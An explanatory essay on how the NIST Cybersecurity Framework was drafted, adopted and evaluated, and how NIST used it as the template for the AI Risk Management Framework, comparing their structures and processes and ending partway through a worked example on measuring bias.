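# The NIST Cybersecurity Framework as the template for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

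## How the Cybersecurity Framework was made, 2012 to 2014

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in February 2014. NIST drafted it over a year with the companies it hoped would use it. Nine years later, the agency followed much the same plan for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Neither document binds a private company by itself. The CSF has been in use for more than a decade, so its history is some of the best evidence of what a voluntary framework for AI can achieve.

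NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops standards and guidelines. According to NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*, an online account of the drafting, it was chosen to develop the framework because it had no regulatory power and was known as an unbiased source. It had to win over the companies that owned critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, banking and communications. Private companies own and operate most of this infrastructure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

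### Why it was voluntary

Before the framework, Congress tried to legislate. In 2011 and 2012, the 112th Congress considered a comprehensive Senate bill, proposals from the Obama administration and several House bills, but it enacted nothing on the security of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), Congress's non-partisan research arm. Supporters of new regulation argued that voluntary effort had not protected critical infrastructure well enough and that rules had worked in electricity and finance. Opponents expected federal requirements to be costly and ineffective, and to hinder innovation. One bill, S. 3414, offered companies an incentive by shielding them from punitive damages after an attack if they substantially complied with a set of voluntary practices. None of the major proposals had NIST coordinating a framework.

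The White House began drafting an executive order in 2012. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can draw only on powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Congress had authorized the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for chemical plants, and the Coast Guard to do the same for ports and ships. Where Congress had not granted such authority, the president could not create it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also could not easily shield companies from lawsuits, an inducement that earlier bills had offered.

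The CSF was voluntary because the White House had no general mandatory scheme that it could have chosen instead. NIST's leadership also believed in the voluntary approach, but that approach was not chosen over regulation.

### Executive Order 13636

On 12 February 2013, President Barack Obama signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013). Section 7 gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and a year to publish a final one. The framework had to be flexible, cost-effective and technology-neutral, and it had to include guidance for measuring how well an organisation was implementing it. It also had to incorporate voluntary consensus standards "to the fullest extent possible". These are technical standards that the affected parties agree on through an open process, and they are binding only if a law or contract makes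 them so. A 1995 statute and guidance from the White House budget office already steered federal agencies towards such standards.

Other sections promoted use of the document. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to set up a programme to support adoption. WilmerHale's *NIST and DHS Release Final Cybersecurity Framework Roadmap and Voluntary Program* described the programme, which opened in 2014 and offered companies self-assessment materials and on-site evaluations by the department's staff. Three departments had 120 days to recommend incentives and state which incentives would need legislation. The Secretary also had 150 days to list the infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The owners would be told in confidence that they were on the list, which could not include commercial information technology products.

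Finally, agencies that already regulated infrastructure security had to judge whether their rules were sufficient, and whether they had clear authority to impose requirements based on the framework. This review was the only part of the order that might have turned the framework into regulation, and it did not. It focused on the Department of Homeland Security, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services. In May 2014 the administration concluded that existing rules were enough "when complemented with strong voluntary partnerships". Independent regulatory agencies were exempt from the review, though the order encouraged them to take part. Under Section 12, the order could not be read as adding to any agency's powers.

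### A year of drafting

NIST started within two weeks. On 26 February 2013 it published a request for information, asking companies how they managed risk and which standards they already used, and by 8 April it had more than 270 responses. At the first workshop, on 3 April at the Commerce Department in Washington, NIST mostly explained the process. Patrick Gallagher, then NIST's director, said there that the right kind of leadership in this case was "to lead by following". His speech is on NIST's website under the title *Cybersecurity Framework Workshop*.

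The main work took place at four workshops on university campuses. NIST's official notice of publication, *Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), lists their dates. In Pittsburgh (29–31 May), participants worked through themes from the responses and told NIST which topics to cover and which to avoid. NIST released an annotated outline on 1 July, and participants in San Diego (10–12 July) discussed what it should contain. A full discussion draft followed on 28 August. In Dallas (11–13 September), participants asked NIST to write the central list in terms of outcomes, and version 1.0 does describe results to achieve, leaving the procedures to others.

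The preliminary framework is dated 22 October, twelve days after the president's deadline. NIST opened a 45-day comment period on 29 October and held the fifth workshop in Raleigh on 14 and 15 November, while the comment period was still open. It published the final text on 12 February 2014, exactly one year after the order.

NIST counts more than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments over the whole process, though the number of separate people was probably smaller. GAO identified 2,082 individuals when it set out to survey everyone who had registered for a workshop or had answered a request for information and given contact details. Only 252 of them, or 12 per cent, replied, and they were generally satisfied with how NIST had developed the framework.

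### What consensus meant, and who held the pen

According to NIST's accounts of the drafting, its staff repeatedly gathered comments, summarized them, sent the summaries back to participants and redrafted. The accounts mention no vote. In effect, "consensus" meant that no participant seriously objected, and NIST judged which objections were serious. NIST's Computer Security Division led the work, according to Stine, Quill and Witte (2014), *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. NIST's catalogue lists the finished document under a single author, as Sedgewick (2014), *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity, Version 1.0*.

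Obama had asked for methods to protect privacy and civil liberties, and the preliminary framework had a separate appendix on them. NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (January 2014) reported that the comment period had brought 202 submissions, containing nearly 2,500 separate comments. Commenters valued guidance on privacy, but many objected that the appendix did not reflect consensus practice in the private sector and might limit use of the framework. NIST decided that the appendix "did not generate sufficient support" and dropped it.

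The replacement came from Harriet Pearson, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells. *Privacy Appendix Dropped from NIST Framework*, a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), also mentions worries about corporate liability after a data breach. *NIST Releases Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.0* (2014), a summary by the law firm Jackson Kelly, called the privacy revision the largest substantive change between the preliminary and final versions, and found very few others. NIST wrote the framework, but on this point at least, prospective users could come close to vetoing text that went beyond what companies already did.

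NIST had also offered a definition of "adoption", but commenters proposed others, and the agency reported that there was no consensus. The glossary of version 1.0 does not define the term, which makes any later figure for how many organisations "adopted" the framework hard to interpret.

### What version 1.0 contains

NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) has three parts: the Core, the Profiles and the Implementation Tiers. The Core lists results that an organisation should achieve. NIST sorted them into five broad functions, then into 22 categories and 98 subcategories.

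| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories | Example of a subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Knowing the organisation's systems, data and risks | 5 | 24 | "Organizational information security policy is established" |
| Protect | Safeguards that keep services running | 6 | 35 | "Remote access is managed" |
| Detect | Noticing that something has happened | 3 | 18 | "Malicious code is detected" |
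| Respond | Acting on a detected event | 5 | 15 | "Incidents are contained" |
| Recover | Restoring services afterwards | 3 | 6 | "Recovery strategies are updated" |

The Core lists informative references beside each subcategory. These are sections of existing standards that illustrate a way to achieve the subcategory's result. They come from six documents, only one of which NIST wrote. The others include ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and two standards for industrial control systems from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The instruction to use consensus standards had its main effect here, making the Core largely an index to existing material. NIST warns that the references correspond only generally to the subcategories, so following a cited section does not guarantee the result.

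A Profile is a selection of Core results suited to one organisation. The Current Profile lists the results the organisation achieves now, and the Target Profile lists the ones it needs. The organisation then plans how to close the gap between them. NIST did not prescribe a template for Profiles. The four Tiers describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. Organisations at Tier 1 manage risk ad hoc, often after the fact, while those at Tier 4 adjust their defences using past incidents and predictive indicators, and actively share information with partners.

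NIST states that the Tiers, which resemble grades, are not maturity levels, and it recommends moving to a higher Tier only where the change would reduce risk at a reasonable cost. An organization succeeds by reaching its own Target Profile. The measurement guidance that Obama had asked for consists largely of comparing an organization with that target, and the framework includes no measure of whether attacks become rarer or do less damage.

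### One subcategory at a water utility

The Protect example in the table, "Remote access is managed", has the code PR.AC-3. Its informative references include section A.6.2.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, on teleworking, requirement SR 2.6 of ISA standard 62443-3-3, on ending remote sessions, and control AC-17 in NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Under AC-17, an organisation sets restrictions for each type of remote access and authorises it before anyone connects.

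Imagine a small water utility whose operators log in from home to the computers that run its pumps. A contractor who maintains those computers has a connection that is always open, and everyone uses the same password. Version 1.0 suggests seven steps:

1. The manager sets the scope, here pumping and treatment but not billing.
2. Staff list the systems involved, the legal requirements, and the threats and weaknesses.
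3. They draw up the Current Profile and mark PR.AC-3 as not achieved.
4. They assess the risk. The shared password could easily leak, and an intruder who had it could stop the pumps.
5. They write the Target Profile. For PR.AC-3 they want individual accounts, contractor access only during booked jobs, and sessions that time out.
6. They compare the two Profiles, cost the gap and rank it against others, such as backups that no one has tested.
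7. They make the changes and check their practice against the target from then on.

They would probably consult the ISA standards first for the technical detail, since those deal with industrial equipment. They could also send the contractor the Target Profile as a statement of what the utility now requires, a use NIST recommends.

This helps a small organisation by giving it a ranked list of jobs, in terms that outsiders recognise, with references to follow for each. But the utility alone decides what "managed" means. It could write a Target Profile that kept the shared password and still say it uses the framework, because nobody inspects Profiles.

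### Early doubts, and the case for the design

Critics began objecting before NIST finished the framework, and the Congressional Research Service collected their complaints in December 2014. Some thought the order added little to existing efforts. Some feared that Congress would put off legislation until it saw how the framework turned out. Critics also disagreed about timing, with some saying a year was too long to wait for well-known precautions and others pointing out that consensus standards usually take several years. Some infrastructure companies reportedly delayed implementing the framework while they waited for more federal guidance.

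Observers also disagreed about how much force the voluntary framework would have. Some thought voluntary measures had a poor record. Others expected the framework to become regulation in practice. David Kepler, testifying to the Senate in March 2013, warned that publicity about which high-risk industries had joined might force companies into prescriptive standards. This fear had some legal basis, because a litigant could cite government recommendations as evidence of what reasonable care required, even where no statute required companies to follow them.

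Gallagher had argued for the voluntary design at the first workshop. He said that security depends on a system bigger than any one company or the government, so it needed practices that firms would build into their daily business. He told participants the product would "only be useful if it's your work product". NIST would not tell companies how to build products or run their affairs; companies would state their needs and the market would meet them. Solutions developed this way could also spread abroad, because other countries faced the same problem. Version 1.0 adds that organisations face different threats and can tolerate different risks, so one method would not suit them all.

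These are good reasons to expect companies to use a framework but weaker reasons to expect fewer breaches, since a framework can be popular because it requires little that its users do not already do. The evidence in 2014 was inconclusive. That August, NIST asked for comments on early experience with the framework and posted more than 60, which showed wide differences in understanding and use, even within single sectors. The Congressional Research Service thought it was too early to judge.

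### The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014

Both chambers of Congress passed the *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014* on 11 December, and it became law a week later as *Public Law 113–274* (2014). Under the act, NIST must "on an ongoing basis, facilitate and support" a voluntary, consensus-based and industry-led set of standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. This made NIST's role permanent. In January, the agency had still planned to act as "convener" only until a non-government organisation could take over the framework.

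The Act also limited NIST's role. NIST may not require specific solutions, products or designs. No federal, state or local agency may use information that a company gives NIST for this work to regulate that company. The Act gave no one regulatory authority and authorised no extra money. Critics who feared that the order would displace legislation were partly right, because Congress did legislate but only wrote the voluntary arrangement into statute.

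Congress directed the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to study how far the infrastructure sectors had adopted the standards, why they had or had not done so, and how successful the standards had been. Because the framework had no regulatory power behind it, GAO would have to rely largely on what companies were willing to disclose.

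## A decade of voluntary use in cybersecurity, and the turn to mandatory rules

There are many surveys of self-reported CSF use, few government counts of actual use, and almost no studies of its effect on breaches.

### What organisations said about their use

The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 per cent of US organisations used the CSF in 2015, and forecast that 50 per cent would use it by 2020.

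A survey from early 2016 had similar results. Dimensional Research questioned 338 US IT and security professionals for Tenable, which sells security software. Gabe Friedman reported that 43 per cent had adopted the CSF or planned to within a year. According to SC Magazine, 14 per cent planned to adopt it in that time, which would leave about 29 per cent already using it. Of those who had implemented it, 70 per cent said they did so because it was best practice, not because a contract or business partner required it.

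Many users of the framework applied only part of it. Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption Linked to Higher Security Confidence* (2016) reports that 64 per cent of current users applied some of the recommended controls but not all, and that 83 per cent of those planning to adopt the framework expected to do the same. More than half of current and future adopters thought full conformity would take a high level of investment. The framework allows partial use, since a Profile is a selection from the Core, but this means that a "user" might be applying a great deal of it or very little. Tenable also had a commercial interest in the framework, and its press release advertises a dashboard for tracking CSF controls.

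Later surveys found higher rates of use in narrower groups. GAO reported in 2022 that the Department of Energy had polled 145 cybersecurity experts from 77 energy companies. Among those who answered, 71 per cent said they had implemented the CSF, most of them alongside the department's own assessment model. In late 2019, 63 of the 100 small and medium-sized businesses that responded to a Department of Homeland Security survey used the framework. In a 2024 healthcare study that the American Hospital Association (AHA) helped to produce, almost six in ten of the 58 respondents said the CSF was their primary cybersecurity framework.

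People who answer cybersecurity surveys are probably more interested in the subject than people who don't, so the true share of organisations using the CSF is likely to be lower than these later figures, but nobody knows by how much.

### GAO's search for a measured figure

GAO examined use of the CSF for Congress in four reports. In the first, published in December 2015, GAO found that Homeland Security was promoting the CSF but could not tell whether the promotion worked. The department eventually responded by asking people who attended its 2017 webinars how satisfied they were. By 2018, 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had guidance on implementing the CSF, but GAO found that none of the nine federal agencies responsible for those sectors had measured its use. Two years later, GAO interviewed 12 organisations from six sectors. All used the CSF at least partly and reported some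 benefit, such as identifying risks, but only two of the nine agencies had a method for measuring use across a sector.

GAO published its fourth report in February 2022. By then, agencies had determined how widely the framework had been adopted in three sectors, taken first steps in four and done nothing in nine. The measurements GAO described in those three sectors were quite different from one another.

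| Sector | What the agency counted | Result | Why organisations took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | Contracts with a clause requiring NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements that the Department of Defense had matched to the CSF | About 95 per cent of contracts, June 2020 | Defence procurement rules |
| Government facilities | Federal agencies' reports on their cybersecurity risks | 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk, May 2018 | A presidential order |
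| Water and wastewater | Utilities judged to have adopted the CSF during voluntary assessments | 146 of 264 eligible utilities, October 2021 | They asked for help |

Two of the three sectors were subject to mandatory requirements. The defence figure is also a count of contract clauses, which a contractor can sign without securing its network. The department's inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether contractors complied with the clause.

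The best-known evidence of improvement comes from water, the only one of the three sectors where participation was voluntary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed utilities at their request and gave them action plans. The utilities reported carrying out 38 per cent of the activities covered by the CSF's functions at the first assessment and 50 per cent after two follow-ups. The often-quoted rise of 32 per cent is this gain of 12 percentage points as a share of the initial 38 per cent.

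EPA's improvement figure is weak evidence for the framework. The utilities had asked for help, so they were presumably more motivated than most, and the help itself may have produced the gain. EPA did not compare them with similar utilities that received no help. It counted 146 utilities as adopters, the same number that completed all three assessments, which suggests that the figure excludes those that dropped out. A utility that carries out more of the listed activities has also not necessarily suffered fewer intrusions.

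Agencies failed to measure adoption of the CSF mainly because organizations did not have to answer their questions. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food and agriculture sector and got too few replies to use. The Treasury said it had no authority to make financial firms respond. Homeland Security's survey of small businesses drew no more than 40 respondents from any one of its eight sectors, each of which contains thousands of firms. Agencies also lacked an agreed definition of adoption, which NIST had not supplied in 2014, so they counted what they could, such as downloads, which show interest at most. The Department of Energy counted 2,253 downloads of its toolkit, and NIST counted about 1.6 million downloads of the CSF by October 2021.

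GAO has since closed eight of the ten recommendations it made in 2020. Those to Energy and the Treasury are still open on its latest list, which runs to June 2026. GAO closed Agriculture's without a measure of improvement, after the department concluded that the extent of improvement was unknown, partly because companies were unwilling to share information. The Department of Health and Human Services reported coverage of 70.7 per cent of the CSF among hospitals that answered a survey. Homeland Security came closest to measuring an outcome. Among organisations enrolled in its scanning service, the average number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit fell between April 2022 and June 2023. But these organisations had a reason to fix the flaws the scans found, whether or not they used the CSF.

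The Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a regular survey of state and local governments, scored their security programmes against the CSF on a seven-point scale. In the 2023 round, 4,210 organisations took part and the scores of returning participants rose by 4 per cent, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024). The Center stopped running the review on 1 October 2025, after federal funding for its work on the survey lapsed.

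### Whether it reduced harm

A University of Maryland team made the most direct attempt to connect CSF practices with breaches. It built an online self-audit based on the framework, which 153 companies completed. The researchers looked the companies up in four breach databases covering 2014 to 2017 and tested which practices went with fewer breaches of each type. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *UMD-Smith Delivers Pioneering Cybersecurity Research* (2017) reports that firms whose chief executive worked closely with the IT security team had fewer breaches caused by staff behaviour, such as falling for phishing emails. Jon Boyens of NIST, which co-sponsored the work, called it the first evidence of its kind.

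The study has serious limits as a test of the CSF. Every company went through the same CSF-based audit, so the study compares firms with different practices and has no group that did without the framework. The companies reported their own practices. The project took two years and the breach records went back three, so some breaches probably happened before the companies reported the practices meant to explain them. Testing many practices against several kinds of breach will also produce a few links by chance.

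The timing problem affects most research in this field. Firms often buy security after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it, so in raw data the best-protected firms tend to report the most incidents. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, works around this using a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021. The survey asked firms which of 20 security controls they had and whether they had handled an attack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, the chance of an incident was about 2 percentage points higher for each extra control a firm had.

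They then used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many controls a firm has but affects incidents in no other way. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully implemented cybersecurity guidance that the Israeli government issued in 2017. They worked with the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, and proceeded in two stages:

1. They estimated how many more controls the full implementers had than other firms of similar size, industry and internet use. The answer was about 1.2.
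2. They related incidents only to the part of the difference in controls that the first stage predicted. Each extra control now lowered the chance of an incident by about 4.7 percentage points.

Six basic controls had a large estimated effect: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the maker still supports, and encryption. For large firms with high revenues that sold online and used cloud services, having all six cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent. This estimate is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a standard error that implies a 95 per cent range from a drop of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5. Incidents here include attempted attacks that security staff had to deal with.

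This supports the controls, but it does not test the CSF or any other framework. Gandal and colleagues counted the controls firms had in place, regardless of why they had adopted them, so a firm could have all six basic controls without having heard of NIST.

The first stage is arguably more relevant to the CSF, because it compares firms that fully implemented a government guide with firms that knew of it but did not. The firms that implemented it had 1.2 more of the 20 controls, which corresponds to a chance of an incident about six percentage points lower. Even that may overstate the guide's effect, because the researchers treat full implementation as a sign that a firm was vigilant, and vigilant firms would probably have bought more security anyway. If those firms also protected themselves in ways the survey did not count, the estimated effect of the controls is too high as well.

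### How a voluntary framework gained force

The CSF became mandatory for federal agencies in May 2017, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13800. The order told agency heads to use the framework and to report on their risks within 90 days. A year later, 71 of 96 agencies were rated at risk or high risk, as the table shows. GAO attributed these ratings partly to agencies not having adopted the framework's elements, even though the order required them to use it.

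Private companies faced less direct pressure. The Federal Trade Commission uses its general power against unfair and deceptive practices to bring cases over careless data security. In 2016 its staff published a comparison of past cases with the CSF's five functions, and pointed out that a company cannot "comply" with the framework because it is not a checklist. Still, company lawyers could now read the functions as a rough guide to what the Commission considered reasonable data security.

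Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 rewarded businesses for following a named security framework by creating a safe harbor from some liability. A business sued over a data breach can defend itself against certain claims by showing that its written security programme reasonably conformed to the CSF or another listed standard. Utah and Connecticut passed their own versions in 2021, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. Congress had considered this incentive in S. 3414 but never enacted it. Under these laws, someone other than the company may examine whether it followed the framework, but only after a breach and a lawsuit.

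Insurance may be another incentive. In the 2024 healthcare study, organisations that used the CSF as their primary framework reported one-third lower growth in cyber insurance premiums, according to AHA. This is weak evidence because the study had only 58 respondents, and well-run hospitals might both choose the CSF and get cheaper cover for other reasons. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms focus on what their regulators require and were unlikely to implement the framework unless it was mandatory. The industry's coordinating council had written a profile based on the CSF and was asking regulators to recognise it.

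### Colonial Pipeline and the turn to mandatory rules

On 7 May 2021 criminals used ransomware to attack Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel from Houston to the south-eastern United States, and fuel ran short across the region. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told a Senate committee that June that the attackers had come in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. A single breach can't show how well the CSF works, but its Core had included "Remote access is managed" since 2014, and the federal security guidelines for pipelines were voluntary.

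The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of Homeland Security, already had legal authority over pipeline security, so it did not need a new law. It issued its first binding directive 20 days after the attack and a second in July. According to GAO, the two directives required operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to the government, draw up contingency plans, test their existing practices and put specific protections in place. In December TSA extended requirements to freight and passenger rail, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents. By then it had also tightened its rules for airports and airlines.

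The White House still used voluntary guidance where it lacked the authority to impose rules. In a July 2021 memorandum, it directed the Department of Homeland Security to write performance goals for critical infrastructure, and the department published a set for all sectors in October 2022. GAO notes that each goal matches a practice in the CSF. However, the list is short and sets the same baseline for organisations of every size.

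The Biden administration made the change of policy explicit in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, five weeks after NIST released the AI RMF. The strategy credited voluntary approaches with meaningful improvements but said that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". GAO's reports contained little data to support either claim. The administration wanted agencies to set minimum requirements under their existing powers and Congress to fill the gaps in those powers. It named the CSF as a basis for the new rules.

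Companies had generally liked the framework's flexibility, and PubKGroup's *Industry Urges NIST to Preserve Key Attributes in Updating its Cybersecurity Framework* describes comments asking NIST to preserve it. NIST published version 2.0 in February 2024, still as a voluntary document. In March 2023, EPA had tried to make cybersecurity mandatory for public water systems by telling states to include it in their regular inspections. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and skipped the proper rulemaking procedure. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and EPA withdrew it in October, leaving cybersecurity largely voluntary in the sector that had supplied the best-known evidence for voluntary use of the framework.

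The resulting rules differ by sector. Mandatory standards for the electricity grid are older than the CSF. TSA renewed its pipeline directives in the years after Colonial. In November 2025, the Department of Defense began phasing in checks, under new contracts, that suppliers meet security requirements they had previously only promised to meet. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours once Homeland Security completes the necessary rule, but the department missed its October 2025 deadline.

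There is also little evidence that mandatory rules work better. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), produced for the training company SANS, surveyed 330 professionals around the world who protect industrial systems. Some 58 per cent had at least one facility under mandatory cybersecurity rules. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones but roughly half the financial losses and risks to physical safety. But if 22 per cent of the 330 had an incident, as the survey reports, that is only about 73 organisations, of which nine or ten lost money or data and about six faced a safety risk. Splitting so few cases between two groups could easily produce a difference of half by chance.

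Christopher has firmer numbers on spending. When respondents were asked where compliance had led to investment, 72 per cent named logging, monitoring and detection, and 67 per cent named tools for tracking equipment. Compliance was also incomplete, with 26 per cent of the organisations with regulated facilities reporting a possible violation, found by an audit or by the organisation itself.

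## How NIST built the AI framework on the same plan, 2021 to 2023

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence authorization act, Congress directed NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy [AI] systems", according to *AI Risk Management Framework Is Among Emerging Federal Initiatives on AI* (2021), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley. Congress chose a voluntary framework even though, unlike the White House in 2013, it could have written binding rules.

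In a request for information published in the Federal Register (2021) on 29 July 2021, NIST wrote that it "will model its approach" on the way it had developed the CSF and the 2020 Privacy Framework, a similar voluntary guide to privacy risk. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), published that December, proposed a Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers, and described this structure as "similar to" that of the two earlier frameworks.

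Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department official, also wrote in Brookings' *NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023) that the AI RMF "follows the template" of both the CSF and the Privacy Framework. He thought the Privacy Framework had made less difference than the CSF because European and Californian privacy laws had already pushed companies into large compliance programmes. AI law was still unsettled in early 2023, so he expected the AI RMF to benefit from arriving early, as the CSF had. He was optimistic partly because he believed that a large majority of US companies had applied the CSF, a share that no government agency had managed to measure.

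### The two processes compared

| Stage | CSF | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Executive order, February 2013 | Act of Congress, 2020 |
| Request for information | 26 February 2013 | 29 July 2021 |
| Outline | Annotated outline, July 2013 | Concept paper, December 2021 |
| Full drafts | August and October 2013 | March and August 2022 |
| Workshops | Five | Three |
| Version 1.0 | 12 February 2014 | 26 January 2023 |
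| Time from request to version 1.0 | Just under 12 months | 18 months |
| Participation, as NIST counted it | More than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments | About 400 sets of comments on drafts, from more than 240 organisations |

The extra six months gave commenters more time between drafts. NIST also extended the deadline for the first request by nearly four weeks, to 15 September 2021 (NIST, 2021). The participation figures for the two processes count different things, so they do not show which process was larger. The AI RMF figures come from NIST's press release.

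The participants did change. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 submissions, including ones from OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. NIST's list for the second draft includes Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None of these three existed when NIST was drafting the CSF in 2013. Other commenters had little obvious connection with power grids or pipelines, such as the job site Indeed, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and IBM, and their trade associations still commented in large numbers.

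Some of the newcomers wanted NIST to address dangers that few companies were managing yet. The concept paper had mentioned catastrophic risks to society and the need to keep "ever more powerful" AI systems aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, complained that the first draft had no clear equivalent of this passage and asked NIST to restore it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also asked for more emphasis on unlikely but catastrophic events.

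NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that where a system poses unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. This is strong language for a voluntary guide, but the organisation itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable.

### What NIST kept and what it changed

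| Part | CSF 1.0 | AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage |
| Categories | 22 | 19 |
| Subcategories | 98 | 72 |
| Profiles | Current and Target | Current and Target, plus profiles for particular uses and for technologies that many sectors share |
| Implementation Tiers | Four | None |
| Informative references | Beside each subcategory, drawn from six documents | None in the Core; a separate Playbook offers suggestions and references |
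| Characteristics of a good system | No list | Seven |

The CSF's functions roughly follow the course of an attack, while those of the AI RMF follow the decisions an organisation makes about a system:

- **Govern** (19 subcategories) covers policies, training and responsibility. Senior executives, for example, take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems.
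- **Map** (18) establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. By the end the organisation should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure** (22) covers testing, before release and while the system is in use.
- **Manage** (13) covers what to do about the results. The organisation ranks the risks, considers alternatives that do not use AI, and prepares to switch off a system that misbehaves.

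In its comments on the first draft, the technology trade association ITI (2022) again asked for a separate Respond function like the CSF's, arguing that some incidents are inevitable. NIST kept incident response inside the Manage function.

Govern applies throughout the other three functions. NIST listed it last in the concept paper, to stress that governance continues for as long as a system is in use, but put it first in version 1.0. The CSF gained a function of the same name in version 2.0, whose six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025). The AI RMF came out a year before CSF 2.0, but the dates alone do not establish that NIST took the idea from it. The Privacy Framework already had a Govern function in 2020, and the first CSF had included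 some governance results under Identify.

The seven characteristics have no counterpart in the CSF. According to NIST, a trustworthy AI system should:

- do its intended job accurately and dependably
- not endanger people, property or the environment
- withstand attacks and recover from unexpected events
- be open to scrutiny, with someone answerable for its results
- let people understand how it reached a result and what the result means
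- protect privacy
- treat people fairly and keep harmful bias under control

The characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and the loss of accuracy may affect some groups more than others. NIST tells organisations to weigh such conflicts openly and in context but gives no rule for settling them.

NIST's first draft sorted the characteristics into technical ones (such as accuracy), "socio-technical" ones (such as privacy), and guiding principles (such as fairness). ITI and the Berkeley researchers objected to the split between technical and socio-technical. NIST removed it, and version 1.0 describes all seven characteristics as socio-technical, meaning they depend on people and institutions as well as software.

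### Why there are no Tiers

The concept paper included Implementation Tiers to help organisations judge whether their staff, tools and processes were sufficient. Three months later, the first full draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), left them out. NIST wrote in a note in the draft that it might add Tiers later if stakeholders found them helpful, but the note gave no reason for the omission.

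Barrett and colleagues replied that Tiers would have little value for many users, and that leaving them out might avoid confusion with the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, then still a proposal. The Act's tiers classify AI systems by how dangerous they are, while NIST's would have described how carefully an organisation manages risk. Avoiding confusion is a sensible reason to omit Tiers. NIST had already dropped them from the draft the researchers were commenting on, so the reply cannot have prompted the omission, but it may have helped to keep Tiers out.

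The AI RMF's lack of Tiers is probably a small loss, because organisations assigned themselves a CSF Tier. Still, an organisation using the AI RMF has no common scale for describing its overall practice, and can compare itself only with the Target Profile it wrote.

### One subcategory on bias

The subcategory MEASURE 2.11 concerns fairness and bias. The result it describes is that they "are evaluated and results are documented". Imagine a company that uses an AI system to screen job applications. Using the related subcategories, it might proceed as follows:

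1. It records what the system is for, which laws apply and which groups of applicants the system could harm (MAP 1.1 and 5.1).
2. It decides how much risk it will tolerate (MAP 1.5).
3. It chooses measures of bias, and records any risks that it cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1).
4. It tests the system in conditions like those of real use, and documents the test data and methods (MEASURE 2.1 and 2.3).
5. It compares the results across groups and writes them down (MEASURE 2.11).
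6. It decides whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1), and gives applicants a way to report problems and appeal (MEASURE 3.3).

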